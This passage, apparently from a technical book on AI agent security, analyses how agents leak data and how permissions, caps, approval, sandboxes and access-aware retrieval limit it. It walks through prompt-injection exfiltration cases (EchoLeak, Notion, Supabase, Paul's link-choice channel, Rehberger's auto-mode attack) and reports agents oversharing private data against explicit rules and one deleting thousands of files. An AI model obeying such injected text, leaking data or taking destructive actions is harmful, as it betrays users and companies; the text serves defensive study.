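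A fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used assistant that can search a user's email and files, shows how this can happen. Companies can label an email confidential and set a data loss prevention policy to stop Copilot from processing anything with that label. Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes Microsoft's advisory of 3 February 2026, which attributed the fault to a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled items from the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders appeared to be unaffected.

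Customers first reported the problem on 21 January. Fox News gives that date as the start of the fault, but it may have begun before anyone reported it. Microsoft was rolling out a fix by 10 February. According to TechInformed, public copies of the incident notices do not include the date the defect entered the software, the number of organisations it affected or the number of emails Copilot processed.

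Microsoft acknowledged the fault but disputed its seriousness. In a statement quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, the company said that the user had written the affected emails, and that nobody gained access to information "they weren't already authorized to see". TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* calls this true but irrelevant, because the policy concerned what the assistant could process, not what the user could read.

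Both positions are reasonable because they refer to different permissions. Copilot stayed within P if P is what the user may read, but it went outside the smaller set that the customers had defined for the assistant. A company may have good reasons for the smaller set. The author of a confidential draft knows what is in it and can keep it out of other messages, but once an assistant has summarised the draft alongside twenty other emails, the user may paste the summary into a message without realising which sentences came from the draft.

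Office 365 IT Pros also tested the policy after the fix. The tester sent an email labelled confidential about a fictitious "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot to search for information on the project. Copilot refused to disclose the email's content but confirmed that it had found a sensitive internal reference. If the project had been a planned takeover, confirming that a confidential email about it existed might have given it away.

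## How retrieved data leaves: outbound paths

Once a sensitive passage is in an agent's context, anything the agent produces afterwards can leak it. A contract price that the accounts clerk's agent fetched in its first search is still in context when the agent writes an email half an hour later. If the agent makes thirty more tool calls, each one could leak the price before anyone reads the final answer.

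*PrivacyPeek* (2026), a benchmark for agents that handle personal data, checks the record of tool calls to see whether the agent obtained more than the minimum its task required. It then asks a follow-up question to test whether the agent will disclose a particular sensitive item left over from the task. The agents often acquired more than they needed, and an evaluator who read only the response would not have seen the excess.

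### Kinds of outbound path

Email is the most obvious outbound path, and a company that blocks it may overlook others. The table lists six paths, with an example of how the clerk's agent might leak one supplier's price through each.

| Path | What the agent does | Who can then read the price |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate message | Mentions the price in a reply to another supplier | The other supplier |
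| Web request | Requests a web address that contains the price | Whoever runs the website |
| Image or link preview that loads by itself | Puts an image in its answer, with the price in the image's address | Whoever runs the image server |
| Write to a shared place | Adds the price to a ticket, shared document or public repository | Everyone who can open it |
| Call to an outside tool | Puts the price in the "notes" field of a courier booking | The courier company |
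| The answer itself | Includes the price in a summary that the clerk circulates | Everyone who receives the summary |

A web request can carry data out in its address, because the server receives the address and usually logs it, even if no page exists there. As dyb points out in *The Read-Only Lie*, a tool that can only read web pages still sends information outward each time it requests one.

An agent's web search tool can also send data out. In September 2025 Willison described an attack by Abi Raghuram on the agent in Notion, an application for shared notes and documents. White text on a white background in a PDF led the agent to collect a list of clients and the revenue from each, put the data in a web address and submit that address as a web search. The search tool accepted addresses as well as ordinary queries, so the attacker's server could log the data.

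Images are convenient for attackers because a browser fetches an image as soon as it displays the answer. ForcedLeak, a 2025 attack on Salesforce's agents, used an image this way. A 2024 attack on Slack AI used a link that the victim had to click, but chat programs that fetch a preview of every link can remove the need for the click.

Two features that seem harmless can also combine to leak data. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send email to its own user without approval. Willison reported in May 2026 that these emails could contain images from outside websites, which loaded when the user opened the message. OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service, can create download links that work without a login. If the address of an image on an attacker's site contained one of those links, loading the image would send the attacker the link, allowing them to download the whole file.

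Limiting an agent to trusted domains may not prevent theft, because an attacker can have an account on one of them. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could by default contact only a short list of web domains, including Anthropic's own. Willison (2026) describes how PromptArmor planted instructions containing an attacker's Anthropic API key. The agent used that key to upload the user's files to Anthropic's file service, where the attacker could download them. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* and Oasis Security's *Claude.ai Prompt Injection to Data Exfiltration* describe thefts through the same service, the latter from a Claude session with no added tools.

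The audience for an answer can grow after the agent has written it. Fortune's *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot* (2026) reports that shared Claude conversations appeared in Google's search results. The users had pressed a button that copies a conversation to its own web address, probably to show it to one person. Google soon stopped listing the conversations, but many remained open to anyone with the link.

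### How little a path has to carry

A path can leak a secret even if the agent cannot write a single word of its own into it. Suppose the agent can only follow links that already exist on a page. If the page has M links, each choice can convey up to log₂ M bits, and a secret of b bits takes

⌈b / log₂ M⌉ requests

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 64 links, each choice conveys 6 bits. A cryptographic key of 128 bits, far too long for anyone to guess, would take 128 / 6 ≈ 21.3, or 22 requests. The scheme is simple, because a common way of writing such a key uses an alphabet of 64 characters and takes 22 of them. The attacker needs one link for each character, and the server's log spells out the key. With only two links, the theft would take 128 requests.

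Many business secrets contain much less information than a key. If a supplier's discount is a whole percentage from 0 to 63, one choice among 64 links reveals it. Whether a company is planning a takeover is a single bit, which is why Copilot's response reporting a sensitive reference to "Project Bunny" could matter.

The calculation assumes that the model never picks the wrong link. If it did so on 5% of requests, independently each time, only about 32% of attempts would produce a correct key. An attacker could raise that to about 85% by making the agent repeat each character three times and taking the majority, but this would need 66 requests. A person's name is easier to steal because a reader can usually correct one wrong letter.

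In July 2026 Ayush Paul used this kind of path against Claude. Claude's chat application can remember details from earlier conversations, and its web_fetch tool can open web pages. According to Willison (2026), Anthropic had tried to prevent data theft by limiting the tool to addresses that the user had typed or that Claude's search tool had returned. An injected instruction to put the user's details into a new address would therefore fail, even if the model followed it.

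The tool could also open links on pages it had already fetched. Paul built a website with a message saying that AI assistants had to give their user's name to enter. It had a link for each letter, and each link led to a page with links for the next letter. Claude spelled out the user's name, home city and employer by following these links. With 26 links to choose from, each request conveyed up to 4.7 bits. Claude never had to construct an address, because Paul had supplied them all and the choice of links carried the data. The site showed these pages only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, which made the trick harder for people to spot.

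Anthropic fixed the vulnerability by stopping web_fetch from following links in the pages it fetches. It paid Paul no bounty, saying it had already found the problem itself. Anthropic's public developer documentation, which Willison quoted in September 2025, listed addresses from earlier fetches among those the tool could open, and warned of residual risk. The fix makes the theft much harder, but the agent still chooses among search results. In principle, an attacker who could get enough pages into those results would again have a limited way to steal data.

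### Who or what starts the leak

An agent may send data down one of these paths because of an injected instruction, because someone asks for too much, or without any prompting. Paul's website and the attacks on Notion and Copilot Cowork all relied on injection.

A person can get data they shouldn't have by asking for it, without forging any authority. Suppose the clerk's agent tells the supplier when its invoice fell due, and the supplier asks whether other suppliers get the same terms. If the agent's search has already retrieved those suppliers' contracts, the agent may answer. A filter for injected instructions wouldn't flag the message because it is an ordinary business question. *PrivacyPeek*'s follow-up questions test for a similar weakness.

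An agent may also pass on data that nobody requested. In *ArguShield*, Fu and Fu (2026) tested for this without an attacker, using agents running on four models and 120 invented tasks in travel, shopping and healthcare, such as booking a hotel. They also gave the agents personal details about the user. Each detail had a label showing whether the agent could send it, should ask the user first or should withhold it. The researchers then checked the tool calls for details that the agent should have withheld or asked about.

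The agents completed 96% of the tasks, but their average rate of unauthorised release was 0.81 on everyday tasks and 0.77 on tasks with stricter limits, on a scale from 0 to 1. For example, a hotel needs dates and a guest's name, but an agent might add a home address because the booking form has room for it. Adding a privacy instruction to the prompt cut the rate to 0.08 or less for every model. It also cut task success to between 48% and 87%, because the agents withheld details that the tools needed. The tasks were designed to elicit oversharing, so the rates don't show how often people's own assistants overshare.

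An agent can leak private data by putting it in a loosely defined text field of a tool call, such as "notes" or "context", and the call still passes a format check. Fu and Fu cite a survey of 2,344 tool specifications for OpenAI's custom chatbots, in which 36.9% had at least one such field.

Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, tested agents that had an explicit rule against sending the data and a plausible reason to break it. They asked five models to draft the background for a product offer and return it as a tool call. The context included an invented person's age, gender, income bracket and occupation, which the model could read but was not supposed to send.

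Dong and colleagues varied the pressure to disclose and the privacy policy. The pressure had six levels, from a form with empty slots for the four details to a memo in which a compliance lead overrode any instruction to leave them out. The policy had four levels, from no visible rule to an explicit ban that took precedence over memos. Each model faced each of the 24 combinations once, for a total of 120 sessions.

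In 60 sessions, the tool call contained at least one of the four details. When a model leaked, it usually leaked most of the profile, averaging 3.25 details. Stricter policies reduced leakage, but by different amounts across models.

| Privacy policy | Sessions with a leak (of 30) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No visible rule | 20 | 66.7% |
| General advice to minimise data | 18 | 60.0% |
| Ban on sending the four details | 14 | 46.7% |
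| Ban that overrides memos and claims of authority | 8 | 26.7% |

Under the strictest policy, the two DeepSeek models leaked nothing in 12 sessions, while the three Claude models leaked in 8 of 18. Across all policies, the leak rate ranged from 20.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 75% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Haiku's rate is low partly because the scoring software could read the tool call in only 14 of its 24 responses and counted the other 10 as leak-free. Among the readable responses, the rate was about 36%.

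These results are only partly about unprompted disclosure. In 100 of the 120 sessions, the agent was given a memo, which is untrusted text that an attacker could influence, so those sessions are a mild form of prompt injection. Dong and colleagues do not report the other 20 sessions separately. They also used a single task, recorded the tool calls on their own machine and sent nothing to an outside service. *The Claws in Plain Sight* is therefore weaker evidence than Fu and Fu's experiment that agents overshare on their own, but better evidence that a written rule doesn't reliably stop them.

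A user might not notice either kind of leak, because many applications show the agent's reply but not the contents of its tool calls, and the reply may not hint at the leak. The two DeepSeek models leaked in 26 sessions, and the researchers' keyword search never found them discussing an exception to the policy.

Dong and colleagues also tested whether a model would reveal the person's income through a choice, as in Paul's attack, rather than by copying it. When the policy allowed the two DeepSeek models to match three income levels to three product tiers, they did so correctly in all 30 calls, which conveys log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits per call. When the policy forbade any use of income, they chose the same tier in all 60 calls, so their choices revealed nothing about income in this small test.

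### EchoLeak and the victim's own permissions

EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, stole data that the victim had every right to read. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, found it and told Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft finished its patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, and Aim Labs published the attack in June. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, gives the researchers' own account:

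1. The attacker sends the victim an email from any outside address. Its instructions read as if they were meant for the recipient and never mention an AI, so Microsoft's injection detector lets them through.
2. The email is long and covers many topics that employees ask about, such as taking leave. Retrieval software that splits it into chunks will then find one close to many different questions.
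3. The victim later asks Copilot about one of these topics. Copilot retrieves part of the email along with the company's own documents.
4. The model follows the email's instructions, picks out the most sensitive item in its context and puts it in the address of an image.
5. Copilot normally removes links to outside websites from its answers, but its filter does not recognise a less common way of writing them.
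6. The victim's browser tries to load the image. A security rule allows images only from approved domains, so the address points to a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list. That service fetches other web addresses on request, and it passes the data to the attacker's server.

The attacker could also keep the email out of Copilot's list of sources by including an instruction never to refer to it. The victim would then see an ordinary answer with no sign of the email.

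Copilot searches a user's mailbox, files and chats with that user's permissions, so every document it fetched in this attack could have been one the victim was allowed to open. The breach came at the last step, when the data went to someone else. A permission check controls what the victim may read, but it doesn't stop an attacker from getting the victim's assistant to send that data out.

Over-fetching increases what an attacker can gain from this kind of theft. According to Ravia, the attack could take anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history, and the attacker used the email to request the most sensitive item there. An attacker gains little if the context holds only the answer to a question about employee leave. Each unneeded chunk makes it more likely that the context also holds something worth stealing.

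Aim Labs called the attack "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to open the email or click a link. The attacker still has to wait for the victim to ask a suitable question, as with the attacks on Gemini and Comet. Ravia gives no success rate.

Ravia also wrote that, to the best of the team's knowledge, no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack. But Aim Labs' *EchoLeak*, a Q&A page on the same flaw, says that companies could label sensitive data or configure Copilot to ignore external email. The page's narrower claim, that the default configuration put companies at risk, is probably right, because ignoring external email would have kept the attacker's message out of the context. Microsoft confirmed that the flaw had affected no customers, and *EchoLeak* (2025), an academic case study, also records no use of the flaw by real attackers.

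### The Supabase demonstration and a credential that could read everything

Weak permissions let an attacker take much more. In the summer of 2025, General Analysis, the company behind the Stripe coupon attack, demonstrated a theft through Supabase, a database service that many small software companies use. Supabase offers a connector that lets developers query a database in plain English through a coding agent, such as the one in the Cursor editor. The connector is based on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking models to tools.

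Supabase databases can have row-level security, rules that limit which rows of a table each account can see. A customer might see only their own support tickets, for instance. In the demonstration, which Pomerium's *When AI Has Root* also describes, these rules restricted both the customer and the human support agent. But the developer's coding agent used a credential called the service role, which bypasses the rules.

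An attacker files a support ticket that contains instructions for the coding agent. Later, a developer asks the agent to list the latest tickets. As Willison (2025) explains, the agent may then follow the instructions in the ticket, read a private table of access tokens and add its contents to the same ticket as a new message. The attacker opens the ticket and reads the tokens. The company's own support system delivers the data to the attacker, so it never leaves through email or the web.

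The attacker needed only one connector, which read the ticket, had access to the private table and could write the reply. If the developer had set it to read-only, as Supabase's documentation recommended, the agent could not have written the tokens into the ticket. The agent might still have leaked them by another path, such as a web request from the editor.

Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) accepts that the attack works but disputes that the connector bypasses row-level security. According to Supabase, the rules remain fully enforced, although a connector may run with higher privilege, "as was this case". This is a fair description of the database, but the rules could not have protected the developer's tables from the agent, because the agent's credential was exempt from them. Supabase also points out that no customer had reported a leak through the connector, and that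 editors such as Cursor ask for approval before each tool call. The theft would therefore normally require a developer who had approved the calls without reading them or had turned approval off.

Supabase had tried to prevent such attacks by wrapping query results in a warning to the model not to follow commands inside them. This reduced the risk but did not eliminate it, and the company now tells developers never to connect the tool to live customer data.

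In this case, the developer asked the agent only for support tickets, and the injected instruction then made it fetch the tokens. An attacker who can direct an agent's searches can reach whatever the agent's credential can read, even if the agent does not over-fetch in ordinary use.

If the coding agent had used the human support agent's account instead of the service role, it could not have read the table of tokens. But the support agent can presumably read every customer's tickets. The attacker could have asked for those, and the coding agent could have copied them into the attacker's own ticket without breaking any access rules.

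## Limiting what a tool may do: permissions, approval and undo

Read-only access works even after an injection has succeeded, because software outside the model enforces it. It would have kept the Supabase tokens out of the ticket. The shop's refund agent can't be read-only, because its job is to pay people, but the shop can limit what each call can do, require approval for some calls and make others easy to reverse.

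### Narrow tools and short-lived credentials

Cline's agent for sorting bug reports had shell access, but it probably needed only two tools, one to read an issue and one to label it. If the agent had been limited to those tools, an attacker could have made it mislabel reports but not install a package.

Narrow tools take work to write and maintain, because each job needs its own. Stripe's *Minions*, an account of the company's unattended coding agents, describes a central server called Toolshed, which offers nearly 500 tools for internal systems and outside services. Each agent gets only a subset relevant to its task. Stripe finds that agents also perform best with a small, well-chosen set.

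An operator can also limit a credential to one task and a short time. Latent Space describes a payment token for shopping agents, part of a protocol that Stripe developed with OpenAI. The token works for one business, up to a fixed amount, until it expires or someone revokes it. The agent never receives the card details.

The refund agent could get a similar credential for each case, valid for one order and ten minutes. A message about the coat could then not trigger refunds on other orders, although it could still obtain £480 for the coat. The shop's software would have to identify the order before the model reads the message, perhaps by having the customer log in and pick it from a list. If the model chose the order, an injected message could make it choose a different one.

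### Caps on amount and rate

The shop already caps each refund at £500, but it doesn't limit how many refunds the agent makes. Let c be the cap on one refund, m the most refunds the agent can make in a day, D a limit on the day's total and T the number of days before someone notices. The shop can then lose at most

T × min(m × c, D)

Suppose the agent can make 200 refunds a day and the shop checks its accounts every three days.

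| Limits on refunds | Most the shop can lose in a day | Most it can lose in three days |
|---|---|---|
| £500 each, no daily limit | £100,000 | £300,000 |
| £100 each, no daily limit | £20,000 | £60,000 |
| £100 each, £600 a day in total | £600 | £1,800 |

In the earlier example, a thousand hostile messages led to fifty refunds and an expected loss of £24,000. A £100 cap alone lowers that to £5,000. Adding the daily limit cuts the loss by a larger proportion, to at most £600 if all the messages arrive on one day. The software must also add up the refunds on each order to enforce the cap, or an attacker can collect £480 in five payments.

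Both limits inconvenience honest customers. Under a £100 cap, anyone who returns an expensive coat has to wait for a member of staff. If ordinary refunds come to £2,000 a day, a £600 limit would stop the service before lunch, so the shop might apply it only to refunds to new bank accounts, which are rarer and riskier. This would keep the shop's losses small, but an attacker could still use up the day's £600 and leave honest customers waiting.

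### Sandboxes

Stripe's coding agents, which the company calls minions, work without asking for permission. Each runs on a disposable cloud machine with no real customer data, no access to Stripe's live services and no unrestricted internet access. A mistake affects only that machine, and a replacement is ready within about ten seconds. Stripe merges more than 1,300 of their code changes each week, after human review.

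The sandbox doesn't make a minion's output safe. Injected text could make the minion write a subtle flaw into a proposed change, and the reviewer would have to spot it. Harm can also spread through anything the sandbox shares with other systems, such as the cache at Cline.

Sandboxes need upkeep too. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* points out that each new capability needs configuring, and that anything requiring the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. A refund agent gains little from a sandbox because it has to reach the real payment system to do its job.

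### What a reviewer has to see

Agents that must act on live systems may need a person's approval. Arent's notes on a talk by a member of Anthropic's detection and response team describe an agent that deleted a live database. They attribute the loss to the decision to let an operator with too little context delete it without approval, rather than to the agent.

Stripe offers this kind of control to businesses that use its payment service. In *Developer keynote*, Bu and Rajpurkar demonstrated it with a customer service agent much like the shop's. By default, Stripe's rule holds every refund for approval, but Rajpurkar set it to apply only above $100. The agent then refunded $50 for a duplicate subscription without approval. When it tried to refund $250 to an unhappy customer, Stripe blocked the call and returned an approval-required error. The agent then requested approval, which Rajpurkar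 gave. The same rule applies to refunds that staff make by hand. An attacker could still request repeated $95 refunds without review, so a threshold like this also needs a daily limit.

Software outside the model should decide which actions need approval, because a forged conversation can stop the model from requesting it, as in the Stripe coupon attack. In *Agentao*, Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026) describe an open-source system in which the model proposes an action and the host application authorises it. They do not claim a formal guarantee of safety.

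The reviewer needs the exact arguments of the call and the source of each one. A summary written by the agent is not enough. In the coat fraud, it might read "coat returned, card expired, refund confirmed by the returns desk", which repeats the attacker's story in the agent's voice. The facts of the call look quite different:

| Item | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Order | One coat | Order record |
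| Amount | £480 | Customer's message; matches the order |
| Payee | New bank account | Customer's message |
| Return | None recorded | Order record |

A reviewer could reject this refund in a few seconds. The shop's software can fill in the last column only if it tracks where each value came from, which requires trust labels. The approval must also apply only to that exact call, so that the agent can't change the account number afterwards.

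### Approval fatigue

People who see many permission requests stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence that users aren't reading the prompts. In a controlled study, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding task and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% when the command came early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

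The testers knew they were in a study and weren't working on their own code, so developers with something to lose might be more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which favoured the automatic mode it was about to make the default. But the result is consistent with users' own settings, as a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off.

If the shop's staff caught only 13.6% of fraudulent refunds, requiring their approval would reduce the coat buyer's chance of success from 1.5% per message to 1.3%. The shop would be paying to review every refund for almost no benefit.

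Users seem to pay more attention when they have fewer, larger decisions to make. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks, compared with 3% of single permission requests. Many of those rejections may reflect taste rather than concern about danger, but they suggest that people read the plans.

### Stripe's controls on its own agents

*Breaking the Lethal Trifecta (Without Ruining Your Agents)*, which combines the slides and transcript of Bullen's March 2026 presentation, describes an internal Stripe design in which a person reviews every sensitive action. Stripe hoped to keep this bearable by limiting how often a reviewer has to stop an agent. Confirmations that don't hold up the agent's next step go into a queue for the reviewer to handle in a batch. The agent makes reversible changes immediately, and a person can revert them afterwards. Bullen also suggested that a second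 model could challenge a bad action before it reached a person, to reduce rubber-stamping. He said Stripe was still early in its experiments with the interface.

A queue would also let the shop compare requests, a benefit that Bullen's slides don't mention. The refund agent handles each message separately, but a person looking at forty requests in one list would probably notice that they all contain the same note from the returns desk.

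Stripe's developers declare each tool's properties in its code, and the agent framework reads these declarations and applies the review policy to determine which calls need review. In the slides' example, a tool for a Google service is declared as making no changes that affect live systems, handling data of medium sensitivity and not broadcasting data inside the company. According to the abstract of a later talk, *Breaking the Lethal Trifecta* (Bullen, 2026), Stripe also uses these declarations to enforce its limits during automated checks on new code, before the software goes into use.

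The policy depends on developers describing their tools correctly. It also treats each tool as a single unit, at least in the example Bullen showed, so it would not distinguish a refund to the original card from one to a new bank account.

Bullen acknowledged a larger gap, which is that agents increasingly write their own code and call a company's existing services directly, without using a declared tool. In March 2026 Stripe was still working on a fix that would route connections from an agent's sandbox through a proxy and attach the declarations to the services at the other end. The minions largely avoid the problem because their machines can't reach live services, but that isn't an option for an agent that has to work on them.

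### Automated approval in Claude Code

Auto mode replaces the human reviewer with a classifier, a model that allows or blocks each action. Anthropic made it the default for Claude Code's individual and team plans in August 2026, and in October announced that most other Claude apps would follow. Anthropic describes the process roughly as follows:

1. The agent may read and search files without a check. It may also edit files inside the project, because the user can review those edits later through version control.
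2. Most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier with the user's messages and the agent's tool calls.
3. The classifier makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking.
4. If the first answer is to block, the classifier considers the action again, this time reasoning at length, and makes the final decision.
5. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the user takes over.

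The classifier never receives the agent's explanations or the text that tools return. Suppose a planted file tells the agent to send the project's passwords to a web address "for validation". The classifier receives only the request to send the passwords, which the user never asked for, and not the stated reason. A separate program scans the text that tools return and warns the agent if it finds a likely injection.

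Because of this separation, the classifier can't tell where the agent got a value the user never mentioned. In the lamp fraud, it would receive a legitimate refund request and a bank account number, but not the courier's notes that supplied the number. The coat fraud would be even harder to catch, because the refund agent's messages come from strangers, whereas a coding agent's user is its owner, whose messages define what the agent may do. A shop that copied this design would have to judge refunds against its own policy and records rather than the user's messages.

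Anthropic has published these error rates for the classifier:

| Test | Number of actions | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff | 10,000 | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| Real actions that went beyond the user's instructions | 52 | Allowed 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send data out | 1,000 | Allowed 5.7% |
| The dangerous commands from the study of paid testers | 1,053 | Allowed 11% |

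The 17% figure is based on about nine missed actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

In the study, the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, and the testers refused only six that the classifier allowed. Adding the testers' refusals to the classifier's would therefore have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. This is good evidence that auto mode is better than inattentive approval. Anthropic said auto mode could be worse than careful approval of every action, and still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

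The 720 failed injection attempts that Willison discussed are weaker evidence for the classifier. With permission checks off and no extra safeguards, Anthropic's latest models resisted all but 0.09% of the attacks, so the classifier had almost no successful attacks left to stop. The attacks had also been optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. The same test gives better evidence for OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which cut the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%, though about one attack in 17 still succeeded.

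Auto mode does worse on harder cases. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a stress test of 128 deliberately ambiguous situations, in which auto mode missed 81% of the risky actions. Many of them were file edits inside the project, which never reach the classifier. Because the situations were chosen to be ambiguous, 81% isn't an estimate for ordinary use, but it does show that auto mode's ability to catch risky actions depends heavily on which actions the classifier receives.

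### Rehberger's test of auto mode

Later in August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on auto mode. According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, the attack began with a request to summarise a web page he had prepared and ended with Claude Code, running on Opus 5, executing his code on the computer. He tested three versions five times each, and 60% to 80% of the runs succeeded. The sample is small, and Rehberger described the results as representative of a motivated attack but not comprehensive.

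Anthropic's study used single, clearly dangerous commands, whereas each step in Rehberger's attack looked harmless, so the classifier had no obvious one to block. Willison (2026) reports that in a few runs Claude noticed the compromise and tried to stop the hostile program, but auto mode blocked the clean-up command.

Willison later accepted a reader's point that this was not a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed instructions from the website. The attacker had set up the agent's environment so that the agent would run the code through its own reasonable-looking choices. A model that ignored every injected instruction might therefore still have run it.

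Rehberger reported the attack to Anthropic, which told him auto mode was working as designed. In his paraphrase, the company called it "a convenience feature backed by a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee." This is compatible with the August study, since a classifier can outperform a tired user and still fail against a determined attacker. Rehberger recommends running unattended coding agents in a sandbox with restricted network access and no accessible credentials, and Willison agrees.

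### Undo

If the shop can easily reverse an action, it can let the agent take that action without approval. The simplest way to make an action reversible is to delay its effect. The agent can save a reply as a draft, propose a code change or schedule a refund for the next day, and staff can cancel any of these in the meantime. For changes that take effect immediately, the shop can keep the old value or a backup.

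Undo works only if someone notices the mistake in time. If staff cancelled 60% of the fraudulent refunds during a one-day delay, the average loss from 100 messages would fall from £720 to £288, but every honest customer would also wait a day.

The agent must not be able to damage the backup. Claude Code reportedly damaged a project's version history when it deleted 48,218 files. Version control also can't restore work that nobody has saved to it. Anthropic now gives auto mode's classifier the current state of the project before any command that could discard unsaved work.

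Payments, messages and disclosures are hard to undo because they put something under another person's control. The recipient of a bank transfer can move the money to another account within minutes, and an email leaves a copy on the recipient's server that a later correction doesn't remove. A stolen password is a partial exception because its owner can make it useless by changing it, but a company has no similar remedy once a competitor has read a confidential price.

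For some payments, the shop can start with a reversible substitute. The agent could issue £480 of store credit, frozen until the coat reaches the warehouse, and the software could then convert it to cash. The coat buyer would gain nothing by keeping the coat, but an honest customer would have to wait for the parcel. A disclosure has no reversible substitute, so the shop has to prevent it.

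## Limiting what is fetched and where it can go

An agent can't disclose a document that never enters its context. For instance, the accounts clerk's agent can't send salary figures to a supplier if its search never returned them. When the agent needs a sensitive document in its context, the company can still restrict where the agent sends information afterwards.

### Checking permissions before the search

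Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, measured what happens when several customers share a search system that ranks text by relevance alone. With no permission check, 98% to 100% of their test probes returned another customer's data. Their remedy is to make permission a condition of the search itself. For a query q from user u, it may return only

{d ∈ D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit}

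where D is the set of documents, θ is a minimum relevance score and P is the company's permission policy.

They built this check into OGX, an open-source framework for agents. In a similar system, the clerk's search for payment terms would run roughly like this:

1. The clerk signs in, and the company's login service issues a token that identifies her.
2. The server translates the token into attributes, such as her team and role.
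3. When the agent requests a search, the server attaches those attributes. The model supplies only the query, so an injected instruction can't make it search as the finance director.
4. The server refuses the search if she has no access to the collection at all.
5. Otherwise it adds a filter built from her attributes, and the database returns only chunks whose labels match.

The labels in step 5 can be out of date, as they were for the clerk who had moved from payroll. Checking every candidate against the document store's current permissions would avoid this but would be slow. A compromise is to filter by the labels first and then check the remaining ten chunks against those permissions. The second check removes chunks the clerk has lost access to since the last refresh, but it can't restore chunks she has gained access to since then.

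Results retrieved earlier need checking too. If the clerk reopens a conversation from when she worked in payroll, its history still contains the salaries. Arceo and Narsing therefore check authorisation at every turn of the conversation.

The guarantee assumes that the login service identifies people correctly, that every document is labeled with the right owner, and that the database applies the filter correctly. It does not depend on the model's behavior, so it holds even if the model leaks everything it receives.

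### Filtering before, during or after the search

A company can filter before the search by building a separate index for each role. This makes searches easy, but *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) points out that each shared chunk must be copied into the index of every role that can read it. If six roles can read a contract, the company has to store it six times and update every copy when it changes.

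Filtering during the search needs only one index, because the database applies the permission rule as it looks for matches. Arceo and Narsing recommend this method and report negligible overhead. They also claim perfect recall, meaning the search finds all the relevant chunks the user may read, however large the archive. That claim is probably too strong for large vector indexes, which save time by following links between neighbouring vectors instead of comparing the query with every vector. A filter can disrupt this process and make the search miss permitted chunks.

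Filtering after the search wastes effort on chunks the user can't read. According to *HONEYBEE* (2025), recall with this method depends mainly on how deeply the software searches and what share of the documents the user may read. Recall rises steadily with depth before levelling off, so a clerk with narrow access needs a deeper, slower search than a director. As a compromise, HONEYBEE groups roles into overlapping partitions and duplicates only some of the chunks.

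*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (Liu, 2026) provides the clearest comparison of answer quality. (This is a different Liu from the one who led the survey of 118 defence papers.) The experiment used 10,000 invented histories of an assistant that talks to several people and remembers what each of them said. The people in the current conversation were allowed to see only some of the facts.

| Method | Contexts containing a forbidden item | Permitted evidence found in the top five results |
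|---|---|---|
| No permission check | 82% | 67.4% |
| Separate memory for each conversation | 0% | 74.0% |
| Rank the top 20, then discard forbidden items | 0% | 97.2% |
| Discard forbidden items, then rank | 0% | 97.2% |

The zeros follow from the design, so the recall figures are more informative. Checking permissions improved retrieval because forbidden items no longer displaced permitted ones. On one type of question, recall without a check fell from 97.4% to 61.6% as the number of similar facts about other people rose from zero to eight. With a check before ranking, it stayed at 97.4%.

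Filtering after the search did equally well only because eight distracting facts could never fill a list of 20. The clerk who can read 2% of an archive would often be left with too few results. Liu's search also matched words instead of vectors, so the experiment doesn't show how a filter affects an approximate vector index.

Filtering after retrieval looks much worse in a study by Namboothiri, cited in Liu and colleagues' survey, where it exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of queries. Namboothiri probably counts text that reaches any part of the pipeline, such as a reranker, while the memory experiment counts only what the model reads.

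### When several people will read the answer

Checking a user's permissions doesn't protect a document when the user's agent is writing to someone else. In *Position*, a 2025 Microsoft paper, Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues argue that enterprise AI must enforce "participant-aware access control", which requires everyone who will receive the output to have permission to read every document used to produce it.

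They illustrate the problem with an email assistant. Bob, who can't see Alice's files, sends her a message:

1. The visible text suggests a meeting and asks Alice to pick a day. Hidden text tells the assistant to look up the revenue of Project X in millions and propose that day of the month.
2. Alice asks the assistant to draft a reply.
3. The assistant searches her mailbox, with her permissions, and finds that the revenue is $7 million.
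4. It drafts a friendly reply suggesting 7 May.
5. Alice reads the draft, sees nothing wrong and sends it.

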